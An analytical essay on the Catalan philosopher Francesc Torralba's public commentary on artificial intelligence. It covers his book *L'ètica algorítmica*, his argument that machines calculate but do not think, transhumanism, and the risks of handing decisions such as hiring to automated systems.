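# Francesc Torralba's public commentary on artificial intelligence

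## Who Torralba is and where he speaks about AI

Francesc Torralba Roselló (Barcelona, 1967) is a Catalan philosopher and theologian who teaches at Ramon Llull University in Barcelona. He writes and lectures about artificial intelligence in Catalan and Spanish, mostly for people who do not work on it. He repeatedly argues that machines calculate but do not think as people do, that people are letting machines decide for them, and that the public should have a say in the criteria those machines follow. He approaches the subject through ethics and religious thought and has no background in computing.

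### Career

Francesc Torralba Roselló has doctorates in philosophy (University of Barcelona, 1992), theology (1997) and pedagogy (2018), according to Edicions 62, which published his book on AI, *L'ètica algorítmica* (2022). The Royal European Academy of Doctors, a learned society to which he belongs, mentions a fourth doctoral thesis, on the spiritual sources of Gaudí's Glory façade at the Sagrada Família. He also translates Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher who held that people become themselves by choosing, and that choosing brings anguish. In a 2026 interview with *El País*, Torralba drew on Kierkegaard and others to argue that life demands decisions and that decisions always carry some anguish. That belief is a reason to worry about devices that choose for people, even if they choose well.

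Torralba directs the Ethos Chair of Applied Ethics at Ramon Llull and a Chair of Christian Thought for the Bishopric of Urgell, in the Catalan Pyrenees. He has published around a hundred books, and few of the best known concern technology. Several recent ones, written after his son died in a mountain accident, deal with grief and hope. According to Ara's newspaper profile *If a student tells me she has attempted suicide twice* (2026), he won the 2026 Josep Pla Prize for *Anatomia de l'esperança* ("Anatomy of Hope"), an essay that grew out of the disenchantment he sees in his students. AI is a minor but increasingly visible subject in his work.

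Torralba also has a formal role in the Catholic Church as a member of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See. He won the Ratzinger Prize in 2023. In January 2025, his dicastery and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on the relation between artificial and human intelligence. His membership doesn't show that he helped write the note, so it is poor evidence of his own views.

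The academy names Catalunya Ràdio, *La Vanguardia* and *El Punt Avui* as the main Catalan media Torralba works with, and describes his work there as popularising Christian humanism, a much broader subject than technology. The one broadcast on AI that it singles out was on "Al vespre", a programme on Televisión Española's Catalan channel. There he discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which concerns human dignity in the age of AI (summarised in the Laudato Si’ Action Platform's *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026). Torralba read the encyclical as a warning about the large technology companies, and added that a misguided model of AI could widen social and gender inequalities and endanger democracy.

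Readers who search for Torralba's name will also find Antonio Torralba, a computer scientist born in Madrid in 1971 who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two are easy to confuse because the newspaper Ara has interviewed both. Ara's *Antonio Torralba* (2025) records the computer scientist's views on AI, not the philosopher's.

### From transhumanism to AI

Torralba's interest in AI grew out of his earlier interest in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, through technology. His academic article *Del transhumanisme al posthumanisme* (2017) argues that the movement has too many branches for a single label and that "transhumanisms" would be more rigorous. His *Espiritualidad y transhumanismo, autotrascendencia y humildad óntica* (2022) argues that however much a biotechnologist wants to control everything that surrounds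 and protects a human being, gaps will remain, and what comes through them will change the person. He presented a more political paper to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences at a Vatican symposium on the future of work. According to the Royal European Academy of Doctors' *Francesc Torralba participates in the International Symposium*, it concerned an "alliance between transhumanism and global neoliberalism".

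The main occasions since then on which he has spoken or written about AI and its neighbouring subjects are these:

- October 2022: a lecture on transhumanism, in a series of debates for the general public in Zaragoza.
- 26 October 2022: publication of *L'ètica algorítmica*, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- January 2023: a webinar called "Algorithmic Ethics" for a philosophy master's programme, covered in La Salle-URL's *Dr. Francesc Torralba reflects on the current challenges of ethics* (2023).
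- 2024: a lecture in the Urgell chair's series on AI, which Alsina, Mejía and Torralba turned into a book in May 2025.
- 3 July 2024: a lecture on what AI means for the idea of the human being, at the Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation.
- 17 January 2025: "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for the alumni of IQS, a school of Ramon Llull University, covered in Ramon Llull University's *IQS-URL hosts a conference on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
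- 2026: the television discussion of *Magnifica Humanitas*.
- 16 October 2026: a long interview with a philosophy magazine, Filosofía & co.'s *Francesc Torralba* (2026).

The July 2024 lecture appears to have taken place on 3 July. The Fundación Pablo VI's account of it gives no date, but places it on the second day of the Spanish bishops' twenty-ninth course on Catholic social doctrine. The foundation's report on the opening day, *Hay que garantizar “el escrupuloso respeto de la IA…”*, gives the course dates as 2 and 3 July. Two other sources indicate the year. The foundation's announcement of the course refers to Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace "last 1 January", the fifty-seventh, which fell in 2024. The theologian Jesús Sánchez Camacho, who spoke on the first afternoon, dated his slides, *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), 2 July 2024.

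### How far the record can be trusted

Most public accounts of these talks come from the institutions that hosted them, which are close to Torralba. La Salle and IQS are both part of the university that employs him, he directs the Urgell chair, and the Spanish bishops' conference organised the July 2024 course. None of the accounts of the webinar, the IQS lecture or the Madrid lecture includes a question or an objection from the floor, so they are decent evidence of what he argues but almost none of how he answers criticism. The audiences were not specialists. The IQS alumni came closest, since the school teaches chemistry and engineering, but his lecture to them was a general one on ethics.

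A second problem is that the words in La Salle-URL's account of the webinar may not be Torralba's. The account repeats, almost sentence for sentence, the synopsis that Edicions 62 had written to sell the book, including its contrast between "technological fetishism" and "anti-technological revulsion". He may have used those phrases in the session, but it is equally possible that he said something else and a press officer copied them from the synopsis. The account's most striking claim, that people are giving away their free will as machines decide for them, is also not in quotation marks. The quoted passages are more reliable, though the English ones are presumably translations.

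The 2026 interview also needs careful attribution. The headline, that technologists "have become the new messiahs", is a quotation from Torralba, but the magazine wrote the introduction, including its examples of the route to work, tonight's series and Saturday's restaurant. The introduction may well be a fair summary of his concerns.

### Three terms

In the Urgell book, Rosa Maria Alsina defines an algorithm as a set of rules or instructions for solving a problem. Long division is an example, and it is easy to say what rules it follows because every step is written down. Torralba often uses the word more loosely, for any automated system that ranks, recommends or decides, which obscures whether anyone wrote down the rules the system follows. In most current AI systems, engineers write a procedure that adjusts the system against many examples until its outputs are right, but nobody writes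 out the rules by which it then decides, so finding out what criteria it follows is a research problem.

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce new text, images or code on request, using patterns in the material they were trained on. A film recommender, by contrast, picks from an existing list. When Torralba's book came out, most people had encountered only AI that recommends things.

Algorithmic ethics, or *algorética* in Spanish, is the ethical examination of how people design algorithms and by what criteria the algorithms decide. Joan-Enric Vives, the archbishop of Urgell, credits the Pope with calling for it in several messages, and treats it in his prologue to the Urgell book as a matter of knowing which algorithms exist and what criteria lie behind them. The term does not assume that a machine can itself be moral. Sara Lumbreras, an engineering professor who spoke on the same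 day as Torralba in Madrid, put the point well: we cannot ask AI to be just, but we can ask it of humans. (The line is hers, although a quick reader of the foundation's account could easily credit it to him.)

Alsina and Torralba, both connected with the Urgell book, disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Alsina insists that it is simply a tool, with no intentions or free will. Torralba told the IQS alumni that it is not a conventional tool, because it learns and evolves. Both can be right, since something can change with use and still have no intentions, but their views lead to different questions. With an ordinary tool, people ask who is using it and what for. Torralba thinks they must also ask which decisions anyone should hand over to AI at all.

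### *L'ètica algorítmica* and the middle position

*L'ètica algorítmica* (2022) is a short book in Catalan, 189 pages according to the university's catalogue record. It covers social networks, virtual life, robotics, mechanisation and the power that comes with data, and how they affect the ways people live, work, think and love. It won the Bones Lletres prize for humanistic essay, which the Royal Academy of Good Letters awards together with Edicions 62. Edicions 62 also published the book, which makes the prize weaker evidence of outside recognition. Torralba told the La Salle students that six theses underlie the book. La Salle-URL clearly identifies only one of them, that the criteria by which machines decide can lead to discrimination.

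The book came out before the excitement over ChatGPT, so Torralba was clearly not responding to it. But the passage his publisher chose to quote refers to the "exponential development of robotics", and readers using chatbots a few months later would have had new questions about authorship and schoolwork. The concern about who sets the criteria also applies to chatbots. By his IQS lecture of January 2025, Torralba had made generative AI his explicit subject.

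Edicions 62's synopsis places the book between technological fetishism and the rejection of technology. It rejects both on the grounds that technology is a human creation, so humans must be able to order it and interpret it with ethics in mind. This argument is more persuasive than the call for a middle position. An enthusiast who thinks progress will turn out well on its own and a pessimist who thinks machines are already in control both assume there is little to decide. They are both wrong if people made the technology and could have made it differently.

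In the same document, Torralba says that citizens need clear criteria and a public dialogue across disciplines, "a debate in the very middle of the agora", to decide what they want tomorrow's society to be like. Without that, he warns, runaway technology "can lead us to the worst of all possible worlds". He calls the alternative technological humanism, which means developing technology under ethical criteria that people have settled in public.

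At IQS, Torralba described the two camps as technophiles, who celebrate the opportunities, and technophobes, who stress dehumanisation and social control, and said the challenge was to find a balance. Sánchez Camacho's slides from the Madrid course present a scheme by Ian Barbour, an American scholar of science and religion, with three responses to technology: optimistic, pessimistic, and one that depends on how the technology develops. Nearly everyone around Torralba takes the third view. Vives contrasts apocalyptic visions of AI with its promise in medicine, then asks for a critical eye. Bishop Jesús Fernández, opening the Madrid course, said that technology was not a demonic instrument but that its effects were not always good. Bishop Ginés García Beltrán, closing it, said that catastrophism paralyses people. The third view is easy to agree with, but it does not yet settle specific questions,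 such as whether a bank may let a model refuse a loan.

Torralba does not stand exactly halfway, either. The worst of all possible worlds and the new messiahs are pessimistic images, and the dangers he named on television were all present-day social ones. His remedies are much milder. He wants transparency, committees and discussion, and nothing in the accounts of his talks suggests that he wants to halt the technology. "We can't waste time on hypothetical debates about the distant future of AI," he told the IQS alumni, asking them to concentrate on current problems and proper use. That is a sensible rule for a one-hour public lecture, but as a general policy it assumes that the hypothetical cases are distant, which is one of the main things people who study AI disagree about.

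Torralba's call for a public debate leaves open what citizens should decide together and what happens if they decide badly. A majority might debate at length and then vote for convenience. His partial answer at La Salle was that ethics committees should check algorithms against the Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would prevent a vote from deciding some outcomes. He bases another limit on his account of what a human being is, where he is far less willing to look for a middle position.

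## Why he says machines do not think as people do

In a lecture in Madrid in July 2024, Torralba said that there can never be an artificial intelligence similar to human intelligence. He bases this claim on his view of the human being, and his reason does not depend on how good machines become. In its account of the lecture, the Fundación Pablo VI quotes some steps of his argument and paraphrases others, including the claim that this can never happen.

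### The argument in Madrid

In order, the argument goes like this:

1. AI has "hijacked" the great concepts that make us human, such as suffering, consciousness and spiritual life.
2. Thinking is more than calculating. ("Since when is thinking only calculating?" he asked.)
3. Human intelligence develops in a body with pain, perceptions and sensations, and these affect how a person thinks. Someone in severe pain thinks differently from someone without it, and a person in love sees life differently.
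4. Human intelligence also has a spiritual side, which has to do with a "metaphysical awakening".
5. AI systems calculate over enormous databases.
6. So no AI can be similar to human intelligence, because ours is "sentient".

The Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri used the phrase "sentient intelligence" as the title of a 1980 book, *Inteligencia sentiente*, in which he held that sensing and understanding are a single act in human beings. If Zubiri is right, human intelligence cannot be separated from feeling, which is roughly the premise Torralba needs to argue that machines do not think as people do.

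Torralba's complaint about hijacked concepts does not support his conclusion. Loose language may explain why people believe that machines think, but the belief could still be true. His fifth step is also imprecise. A chatbot normally calculates each word from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking up its answer in a database. Torralba could accept this and reply that it is still calculation, but a neuron only passes on electrical and chemical signals, and people do not conclude from this that brains do not think.

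The bigger problem is that the word "similar" covers three claims: that machines do not feel, that they do not understand, and that they cannot match what people do. In *Poden pensar les màquines?*, Vicens (2021) distinguishes two views: that artificial intelligence is essentially different from human intelligence, and that it imitates human intelligence with equal results. Torralba clearly holds the first. But something essentially different could still get the same results, so he needs a separate argument to show that machines will fall short.

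### Feeling

Torralba's case is strongest here, at least for present systems. A chatbot has no body to injure and does not face death. It can write a convincing complaint about toothache because it was trained on many human complaints. There is no agreed test for whether a system feels anything, so nobody can prove him right, but he bears little of the burden of proof.

The claim that machines will never feel is harder to defend. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how the parts of a system work together, not on what they are made of. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour cannot change, since every part does the same job. If silicon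 cannot support feeling, the person's experience must either vanish all at once with some particular chip, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually while the person goes on sincerely reporting that a toothache is as bad as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own pain, and he concludes that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the material.

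Torralba can answer that the patient in this story still has a body and a bad tooth that is spoiling the day, and that a chatbot has none of these. This is a good answer, but it implies that the body matters because of how it is organised rather than because it is flesh, and engineers might one day copy that organisation.

The spiritual premise faces a different objection. An article in the Catalan journal IDEES traces much of the doubt about general AI to a dualist tradition that separates the body from the mind or soul. According to the article, that doubt rests on two undemonstrated beliefs: that part of a person is immaterial, and that intelligence is impossible without that part. A theologian may have reasons for both beliefs, but the rest of his audience need not share them. Torralba would lose little by basing his public case on the body alone, because that premise requires neither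 belief and even an atheist could accept everything he says about pain and love.

### Understanding

Torralba quotes the philosopher Jordi Pigem, who spoke in the same 2022 series in Zaragoza. In an interview with Catalunya Cristiana (2023), Pigem illustrated the argument about understanding by imagining a machine translating a poem by Jacint Verdaguer, the nineteenth-century Catalan poet. It can turn *pluja* into "rain", he said, but it will never experience rain or the smell of a wood after a storm. He thinks that intelligence involves understanding, experience and consciousness, and that better electronics will not supply them.

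This argument is persuasive about rain, but less so about some other subjects. Someone blind from birth has never seen red, yet knows that blood and ripe tomatoes are red and can correct a sighted child who gets it wrong. Most people would say that this person understands the word, though with something missing. Understanding then comes in degrees, and how much is missing depends on the subject. A machine that has never lost anyone may have a limited understanding of grief, but it is less obvious what it lacks when the subject is prime numbers, which people don't perceive through the senses either.

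Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, agrees with Torralba but does not appeal to the spirit. In the summary of his talk on anthropomorphising AI, published by the research centre CiTIUS, he compares the appearance of understanding in language models to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion remains even when we know the lines are equal, so the comparison explains well why the "hijacked" vocabulary persists. But anyone can check the lines with a ruler. The closest equivalent for understanding is to set new problems and see whether the system solves them, and machines have been doing very well by that measure.

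### Performance

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, was resolved in November, also with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

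djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. A defender of Torralba might suspect that the machines simply calculate, searching through cases until they find one that breaks a conjecture, but these figures don't support that. If the other results are also only calculation, then calculation includes much of what people used to call thinking.

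The models' failures support Torralba's view better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. This is the sort of weakness one would expect if Torralba is right that perception matters to intelligence. But it is small and measurable, and engineers are working on such weaknesses, so it gives little support to a claim about what machines will never do.

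His better reply would be that he was talking about lived experience, not output. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem, despair of it and feel joy on finally proving it, while a machine that prints the same proof has, as far as anyone knows, experienced none of this. No theorem a machine proves could refute that reply, but the reply concedes that machines may equal or surpass people at any task whose result can be judged from outside, including many that require years of study. His argument would then be no help in predicting what AI will be able to do next year. Anyone who wants to keep a machine away from a decision would also need a reason other than that machines do not think, such as the one in the introduction to his 2026 interview, where the interviewer describes a machine that feels no guilt for what it decides.

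### Whether human life can be predicted

Torralba also said in Madrid that "the human does not submit to calculations and predictions", and that everything that happens is unexpected, including our own death and the deaths of others. He had already used the same idea in his 2022 article on spirituality to call for reverence towards nature and one's own existence as gifts.

Recent results count against it as a claim about what machines can forecast. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people and AI systems put probabilities on future events, many of which depend on what people decide to do. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the platform's Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won the cup before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional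 forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

These results show that machines now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, who are often wrong themselves. Human lives are much easier to predict in aggregate than individually. Torralba gives the example of insurers, who have long been able to estimate how many people of a given age will die in a year. That estimate is no use to a family that gets a call saying a relative has died.

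The remark can also be read as a moral claim that even an accurate prediction about a person should not settle how others treat them. This is probably the more important point, and forecasting contests have no bearing on it. But if this is what he means, he should not present it as a limit on what machines can do.

### The new messiahs

"Technologists have become the new messiahs" is the headline of Torralba's October 2026 interview with Filosofía & co. The clearest reasoning behind it is in an article he wrote nine years earlier. He described techno-optimists as treating technology as the chief redeemer of all of society's political, economic, social and cultural ills, a view he associated above all with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

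In Torralba's account, transhumanism offers a disenchanted age a new utopia after the collapse of the great utopias of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The older utopians wanted to change laws, governments and workplaces, whereas transhumanists want to change the human species. Torralba notes that some Catholic thinkers see a resemblance to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who expected all consciousnesses to converge, with Christ as the endpoint. Transhumanists, he writes, put a connected community of humans and machines in Christ's place. He sees the movement as both a utopia and a business, because its supporters expect to reach the utopia through business. One of his examples is Calico, the biotechnology firm that Google's leaders founded in 2013 with the aim, as he puts it, of killing death.

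Many other writers also connect technology with religion. Barrios Pérez (2021), in *De la promesa de salvación a la religión tecnológica*, looks for the roots of modern technology in millenarianism, the expectation of a coming age of salvation. The left-wing magazine Jacobin (2025), drawing on the philosopher Émile Torres, says Elon Musk sees himself as a "messianic figure" in cosmic history. Diéguez (2026), in *El apocalipsis*, recalls Martin Heidegger's remark that only a god could save us from the dominion of technology. He writes that the remark sounded pessimistic and technophobic at the time, and that the magnates of Silicon Valley now say the same.

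The charge fits some famous people quite well, but it fits "technologists" much less well, since most of them write software and don't promise anyone salvation. Torralba himself warned in 2017 against grouping very different people together, and the headline does that. The charge also doesn't show that the promises are false. A hope can resemble a religious hope and still come true, and whether medicine can slow ageing is a question for biologists. A Christian theologian can't object to the idea of a messiah itself, so his objection has to be that these messiahs promise something they cannot deliver.

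### Transhumanism and the body

In his chapter of Cortina and Serra's *Humanidad Infinita* (2016), Torralba accepts that people are unfinished, "beings in transition", but calls it a mistake to think that technology could overcome vulnerability and death. He returned to the theme in a 2022 Zaragoza lecture on the "fallacies" of transhumanism, listed in Grupo San Valero's programme *¿Un futuro humano?* (2022). By 2026 he was praising Leo XIV's encyclical for the idea that human beings flourish through their limits, according to the Royal European Academy of Doctors.

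His best argument is about the body. In the 2017 article he traces the hope of moving a mind into a machine to three images. The first is Plato's picture of the body as a prison for the soul. The second is Descartes's mechanical body, which could be replaced by any mechanism that worked the same way. The third is the mind as information, which engineers could copy from a brain to a computer like a file. Torralba replies that the body is a place of experience and a language for joy and sadness, and that it is very doubtful whether everything non-material in a person reduces to quantities. Seven years later, in Madrid, he applied the same argument to machines that resemble people.

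Torralba accuses transhumanists of dualism because they think a mind can leave its body, but the article in IDEES traces disbelief in general AI to dualism as well. The article's criticism doesn't apply to Torralba when he relies on the body for his argument, but it does when he brings in a spiritual intelligence that no physical system could have.

Torralba's political criticism is less careful. He calls American transhumanism neoliberal, but he lists free education at every level and a universal basic income among the aims of the US Transhumanist Party. He is fairer to the French transhumanists, who want the state to stop a rich minority from keeping the technologies to itself.

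Antonio Diéguez, whom Torralba quotes in 2017 on transhumanism as a project of secular salvation, agrees with much of this but still wants some of what the transhumanists want. In a 2025 interview with *Telos*, "Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables", he dismisses eternal life as pure science fiction. But he thinks that a better and longer life is already possible, and that it should be made equally available and regulated so that it does not violate people's rights.

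Torralba's argument from finitude does not apply to this position, because someone who lives to 120 in good health will still die. Even Kurzweil, in a passage Torralba quotes, promises only that we will live as long as we want, which he distinguishes from living for ever. Torralba also does not object to the artificial legs, hearing devices and bionic eyes he lists in the same article, although they all remove limits. If people flourish through their limits, he needs to explain which limits he means and why deafness is not one of them.

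## Handing decisions and work to machines

Torralba mainly warns about what people stop doing once a machine can do it for them. According to La Salle-URL's paraphrase, he told philosophy students in January 2023 that people are giving away their free will because more and more devices make decisions for them. Two years later he told the IQS alumni that until recently only humans made decisions. He said that because AI learns and changes, society has to think hard about which decisions to delegate to it and under what criteria.

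People outside theology share this worry. Júlia Pareto, a philosopher at a robotics institute in Barcelona, calls "the abdication of human freedom" the great ethical risk of AI in "la Caixa" Foundation's *The great ethical risk of AI is the abdication of human freedom* (2024).

### The argument in premises

Torralba's hosts reported his conclusions and very little of the reasoning between them. With the gaps filled from what he says elsewhere about choice and anguish, the argument goes roughly like this:

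1. People exercise their freedom by making decisions and living with the results.
2. Devices make more and more of the decisions that people used to make.
3. Someone who lets a device decide does not make that decision.
4. So people exercise their freedom less and less.
5. AI learns and changes, so nobody can hand it a decision once and assume that it will go on deciding in the same way.
6. So society must settle which decisions to hand over and by what criteria, and must keep returning to the question.

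The second premise is true, although the change is less recent than he suggests, since lenders have used statistical scores to decide on loans for decades. The step to the fourth is weaker because it assumes that people have a fixed number of decisions to make, so that each one they hand over leaves them with one fewer. Someone who lets a phone plan the route to work may spend the time saved deciding something more important.

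"Giving away free will" is also stronger than the premises support. Philosophers usually use "free will" to mean a capacity to choose, and a person who lets an app pick a restaurant still has that capacity and has at most used it less. To show that people lose the capacity, Torralba needs a further premise about what happens to them when they stop using it.

The fifth premise needs some qualification, because most AI systems do not learn continuously from the people who use them. A company trains a model, releases it and later replaces it with a new version. For the customer, though, the effect is much as Torralba describes. Unlike a hammer, a system whose choices an employer tested and approved in January may behave differently in June because the supplier has updated it.

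### From restaurants to love

Javier Correa Román introduces his October 2026 interview with Torralba for Filosofía & co. by asking who suffers from not choosing a restaurant. He then asks what happens when the same convenience begins to decide whom we hire or whom we love.

A bad restaurant mostly harms the person who let the app choose it. In hiring, the employer hands over the decision and somebody else, who had no say in the matter, loses the job. Love is different again, because choosing is part of what people value in it. Most people would be pleased to hear that a system had found them the best possible accountant, but many would be uneasy to hear that their husband had married them on a system's instructions, however happy the marriage turned out to be. (Dating apps don't go that far. They decide which strangers a person sees, and leave the rest to the two people.)

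Someone can happily let a machine make decisions about dinner while refusing to delegate weightier ones, such as those about marriage. This supports Torralba's practical conclusion that people should sort decisions into those they will delegate and those they won't, but not the general claim that every delegated decision takes away some of our freedom.

Correa Román also writes that the machine feels no anguish or guilt and never has to live with its decisions. Guilt is useful because it can make a manager who has decided badly reconsider the case. But companies and courts don't feel guilt either, and people still hold them responsible by making them pay compensation or reverse a ruling. A machine without guilt is therefore tolerable as long as some person or organisation has to answer for what it does, which is often hard to arrange.

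### An employer ranks 400 applicants

Suppose a company advertises for an accountant and gets 400 applications. A system ranks them. The manager reads the top five, finds nothing wrong and approves all five for interview. The other 395 applicants get an automatic rejection email.

The manager chose the five applicants in the sense that he could have struck one out. But he never saw the applicant in 212th place, so the system rejected her without any decision from him. The company might say that a human made the final decision, but that would be true only for the five applicants he reviewed, not the other 395.

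Even for the five, approval can be a very weak check. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose equally qualified candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations were strongly biased, participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The study was online and participants had no real vacancy to fill, so managers who have to work with the person they hire might take more care, though those with many vacancies to fill might take less.

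The manager can explain why each of the five looks suitable, but neither he nor the applicant in 212th place can explain why she ranked below them, so she doesn't know what to improve. The supplier may know which data the system uses and still be unable to explain her ranking.

The employer is the obvious party to answer for an error, because it chose the system and made the offers. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an employer might hope that the manager's approval means its decisions don't count as solely automated. The European Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning would seem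 to cover a ranking that a manager nearly always follows. The supplier may have to answer as well. In July 2024 a US federal judge let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, go ahead with a lawsuit against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

Torralba's point about learning adds a further problem to the example. Suppose the supplier retrains the system every year on the applicants whom managers approved. Those applicants are the ones the system itself ranked highest, so retraining reinforces its earlier choices. If it wrongly ranked career changers low in the first year, managers interviewed none of them, and nothing in the new data will correct the mistake. By delegating a decision about one vacancy, the employer has also let the system set the standard for a good accountant.

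None of this shows that the old way was better. A recruiter who spends four hours on 400 applications has 36 seconds for each, and probably couldn't explain each decision either. The difference is mostly one of scale, because a tired recruiter makes haphazard mistakes at one company, while a popular system can make the same mistake about the same person at every company she applies to.

### Delegating as a free choice

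People often hand decisions to others without being accused of giving up their free will. A patient lets a doctor choose the drug, and a walker follows a map. Both chose whom or what to trust, and either can change their mind by asking for a second opinion or taking another path. On this view, delegating is one way people use their freedom, and someone who had to make every decision personally would be less free because they would have no time for anything else.

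The Spanish blogger Ramón Besonías makes a similar objection to Éric Sadin, a French writer who sees modern comfort as a dangerous delegation of our faculties. In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, Besonías (2026) accepts that technology constrains people as well as relieving them; a driver, for example, loses the cyclist's slow view of the landscape. But he considers this trade unavoidable and complains that Sadin casts people as passive victims. He adds that without technical progress, Sadin might be working twelve hours a day in a mine instead of writing philosophy.

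For the restaurant and the route to work, this objection seems to me right in substance but the hiring case is harder.

The employer can switch the ranking off next year and go back to reading applications, but the applicant never agreed to it and can't switch it off. A patient's trust in a doctor is also safer than the comparison makes it seem, because the doctor could lose their licence and can usually explain the prescription.

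A defender of Torralba can question whether even the employer can go back to doing the work itself. After five years of approving rankings, the office staff may no longer know how to read 400 applications well. The employer could still formally stop delegating, but the staff would then do the job badly. This loss of capacity is the missing premise, and researchers can test it.

### Do people lose the skill?

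The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, so they seem to have got worse at an old skill within months.

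The drop is large, but the study was observational. The two groups contained different patients, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may simply have been more rushed. The researchers also did not test whether the skill returned after a few weeks without the AI, which matters for whether people can take back decisions they have delegated.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, though on learning a skill rather than losing one. In it, 52 programmers, most of them junior, worked on short tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help, and the AI group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

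How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Participants who let it write all the code tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things did much better. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. The session lasted little more than an hour, and a quiz taken straight afterwards can't show what people would know after a year of work.

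Together these results make the reply plausible for skills people need to check a machine, but they don't show that it holds for delegation in general. Many people who grew up with calculators are poor at long division, and this hardly limits their freedom, because calculators are cheap and reliable and nobody needs to overrule one. A hiring manager, however, sometimes needs to overrule a ranking. An employer persuaded by Torralba could have managers read a random sample of 20 applications before seeing the system's ranking. This would keep them in practice and might turn up a good candidate the system had ranked low.

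### The Vatican paper on neoliberalism

People can keep a skill and still be unable to use it, because competitors won't wait for them. Torralba came close to this point in his paper on transhumanism and global neoliberalism at a symposium of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. The Royal European Academy of Doctors dates the symposium to 14 and 15 October without a year. The Holy See Press Office's *The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences holds an international symposium* (2019) announces a meeting with the same title on the same days, so he spoke in 2019, three years before his book on algorithms.

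Transhumanists say that people in a democracy would be free to choose their own enhancements. Torralba replied that this freedom is hard to guarantee in an economy where what counts is maximum performance at the lowest possible cost, and where the human being has become a kind of performance machine. If a pill let warehouse workers do without sleep, for example, nobody would have to force a worker to take it, but one who declined would soon be competing with colleagues who took it. Torralba also argued that transhumanism might make people less tired, but they would still live in a system that depends on growth, overproduction and excessive consumption.

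This is a better argument about freedom than the one he gave at La Salle, because it explains how people can lose a choice in practice while formally keeping it. It also applies to the ranking system. An employer who reads every application by hand takes three weeks to make an offer, and by then the best candidates have accepted jobs elsewhere. Applicants who use chatbots to send out five times as many applications give employers even more to read. Each of them acts sensibly, but the result is that few employers have time to read applications properly.

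It is less clear whether neoliberalism is to blame. *La bioética del transhumanismo o la bioideología neoliberal* (Brito Alvarado and Sedeño Valdellós, 2026) shares Torralba's view that biotechnologies have become ideological and economic instruments under neoliberalism. But an army or a public hospital with a long waiting list has the same reason to adopt a system that saves time. Competition for speed is older and more widespread than any one economic doctrine, so a remedy aimed only at markets would miss part of it.

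Torralba's remedy was a new global "technoethics" based on human dignity, equity and social justice, with Christian ethics recognised as a voice in the public debate. He also called for a stronger civil society to resist a "new technocratic feudalism". These are aims more than policies, and an employer, or a government that wants to regulate one, would still have to work out most of the practical measures.

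### Jobs

The organisers of the 2019 symposium worried that automation would raise unemployment and that the income from technology would go to capital rather than workers. Torralba's contribution was about the pressure on people who have jobs. He told the IQS alumni in 2025 that AI was disrupting work, personal relationships and research, but the accounts of his 2019, 2023 and 2025 talks contain no forecast of how many jobs will be lost. The Fundación Pablo VI's account of the 2024 course includes a figure of 27% for cognitive jobs but does not attribute it to him.

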